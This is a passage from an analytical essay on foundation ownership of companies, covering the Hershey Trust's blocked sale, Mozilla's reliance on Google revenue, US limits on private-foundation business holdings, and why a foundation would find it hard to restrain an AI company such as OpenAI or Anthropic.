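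Fisher, who was running for governor, publicly opposed the sale and in August asked a local court to block it. The trustees replied that the trust existed for the school, that the founding document let them invest as they saw fit, and that holding so much of one stock was dangerous. Fisher's lawyers agreed that the trust ought to diversify, but saw no need to do it within weeks. They argued that the public was the real beneficiary of every charitable trust, and that a buyer would probably close plants. On September 4 the judge temporarily stopped the sale.

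The trustees had the bids for Hershey by September 14. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion. The trustees met for ten hours on September 17. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. Just before midnight they announced that they had voted 10 to 7 to reject every bid, and the next day the shares fell to $65.

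A Pennsylvania law signed that November made a later sale harder. Trustees who want to sell a controlling stake of this kind must notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary, for example to keep the company viable or to protect the charity's purpose. Fisher also announced that trustees who had favoured the sale would leave the board.

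Klick and Sitkoff estimate that stopping the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, of which the trust lost roughly $850 million. They compared Hershey's share price with the price predicted from movements in the wider market. The estimate covers only one company and leaves out what workers and the town might have lost. Buyers also usually pay extra for control, so the jump in the share price in July doesn't prove that the trustees had supervised the company badly. But the trust was supposed to serve the school's pupils, and on these figures they bore a loss from a decision that protected others.

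The trustees had the votes to sell and could defend the sale as consistent with their mission, but a state official stopped them on behalf of people the founding document didn't name. OpenAI's critics rely on attorneys general to make its foundation act on its mission. But an elected official might oppose a foundation that acted on its mission by shrinking the company, if that threatened thousands of local jobs.

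The trust kept control of Hershey. In 2016, when the trust held 81% of the votes, the food company Mondelez offered $23 billion for Hershey, and Hershey's directors unanimously refused, according to Fortune (2016). The attorney general still had a say in any sale.

### Mozilla's dependence on Google

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, is closer to the AI companies. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation set up the Mozilla Corporation in 2005 and owns all of it, so no outside investor has a vote. The foundation's mission is to keep the internet open and accessible to all.

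Most of the Mozilla Corporation's revenue comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Google has also competed with Firefox since 2008, when it launched the Chrome browser. Eric Muhlheim, the Mozilla Corporation's finance chief, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google. By those figures, Google supplied roughly three-quarters of the company's revenue.

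Muhlheim was testifying in the US government's case against Google's search monopoly. The government wanted the court to ban payments like the ones Mozilla received. Mozilla opposed the ban, and Muhlheim warned that losing the money could start a downward spiral for Firefox. In September 2025 the judge let Google keep paying for default placement, but not for exclusivity.

Mozilla's defence of payments from Google, the dominant search company, may have been right for the open internet, since Firefox is one of the few browsers that doesn't run on Google's or Apple's underlying software. But the foundation also wanted more competition in search, and outsiders can't tell how far the money influenced its judgement. Owning all of the company's shares didn't remove this conflict of interest.

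In 2014 Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine for American users, and it went back to Google in 2017. It has also acted against the interests of online advertisers, even though Google earns most of its money from advertising. Since 2019 Firefox has blocked many tracking cookies by default. This is only modest evidence that the mission mattered, because Google's search ads depend much less on such cookies than other ads do.

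Anthropic also depends partly on Google, but it has other suppliers and many paying customers, so it is less exposed than a browser company with one main source of income.

### The American limit on business holdings

A Danish foundation may be required to keep control of its company, whereas American tax law pushes most private foundations to give up control. A private foundation and its insiders, such as its managers and large donors, may together own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company. Congress passed this limit in 1969, partly because it worried that families were using charities to keep control of their businesses.

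A foundation over the limit owes a yearly tax of 10% of the value of its excess holdings, and 200% if it still doesn't sell them. On an excess of $1 billion, the tax would be $100 million at first and $2 billion later. Foundations generally have five years to sell shares they receive as gifts.

The limit doesn't cover a business whose work directly serves the foundation's charitable purpose, or one that gets at least 95% of its income from passive sources such as rent. A foundation may also keep a stake of up to 2% however much its insiders own. In 2018 Congress added an exception that suited Newman's Own, the food company the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. To qualify, a foundation must own all the voting stock and must not have bought it, and the business must pass on all its net operating income to charity. Most of the foundation's directors must also come from outside the business's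 board and management.

The OpenAI Foundation doesn't need the 2018 exception because it is a public charity, and the limit, like the minimum payout, applies only to private foundations. It could not use the exception anyway, because investors have a claim on most of OpenAI's profits and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Hershey Trust isn't a private foundation either, and Klick and Sitkoff note that its stake would otherwise break the limit.

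If the OpenAI Foundation lost its status, selling ordinary shares would not be enough to comply with the tax rules. Those rules generally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and the foundation elects all of them through its Class N shares. It would have to give up most of that power or persuade Congress to change the law.

Many public charities keep their status by showing that enough of their support comes from the public. Dividends count against a charity in that calculation, but gains from selling shares don't. If the OpenAI Foundation relies on this test, paying for grants by selling stock would put its status at less risk than collecting large dividends.

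### Why AI companies are harder to control

Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that already have plenty of equity and can pay for much of their growth from their own earnings. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 listing and the private sale alongside it. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $1.8 billion. At that rate, it would have needed about 16 years to earn the same amount.

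Share classes can keep new investors from electing directors, but a company that has to raise money every year or two must still keep investors willing to invest. OpenAI's nonprofit agreed in 2024 to give up control because investors wanted a simpler structure. An AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments may not be able to disappoint investors for even one year, while a Danish company with low debt and steady profits can do so for several.

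The Novo Nordisk Foundation took 24 days to replace the directors after the dispute became public. Danish law requires a listed company to give shareholders at least three weeks' notice of a meeting. The replacement was quick for a company whose sales had been weakening for a year, but the same process would be too slow to stop the release of an AI model due within a week.

The missions also differ. Novo Nordisk sells medicine and its foundation uses the proceeds to support medical research, so higher sales usually serve both of the foundation's purposes. An AI company's mission may require it to sell less, or to delay a product even if a rival won't.

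### Preserving a company and restraining it

The Danish research provides fairly good evidence that foundations keep hold of their companies, avoid heavy debt and resist takeovers, even if some of the companies would have lasted anyway. Thomsen and colleagues did not measure how often a company gave up profit to avoid harming people outside it. They could do so by comparing how quickly foundation-owned and other drug makers withdrew profitable medicines after signs of danger.

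None of these cases shows a foundation restraining its company to protect customers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced directors because it wanted the company to grow again, and the Hershey trustees wanted a safer portfolio. Hershey did become cautious after the Second World War, but this was because Milton Hershey's successor wanted to protect the dividends that went to the school. He rationed chocolate and ordered silos for 64 million pounds of cocoa beans instead of expanding to meet demand.

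Carlsberg's foundation has controlled the brewer since the 1880s and spends its income on science. Alcohol harms many people, but the foundation's purpose has never been to make Carlsberg sell less beer, so we can't learn from its history whether a foundation would restrict sales if its mission required it.

Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* argues that foundation ownership can benefit society in the long term but needs exceptional leadership and robust governance. For an AI company, the foundation's leaders would also have to be willing to damage the company. A Danish foundation whose charter requires it to preserve its company can count the company's survival as success, but a foundation devoted to keeping OpenAI going might find it very hard to keep the promise in OpenAI's charter to help a careful rival.
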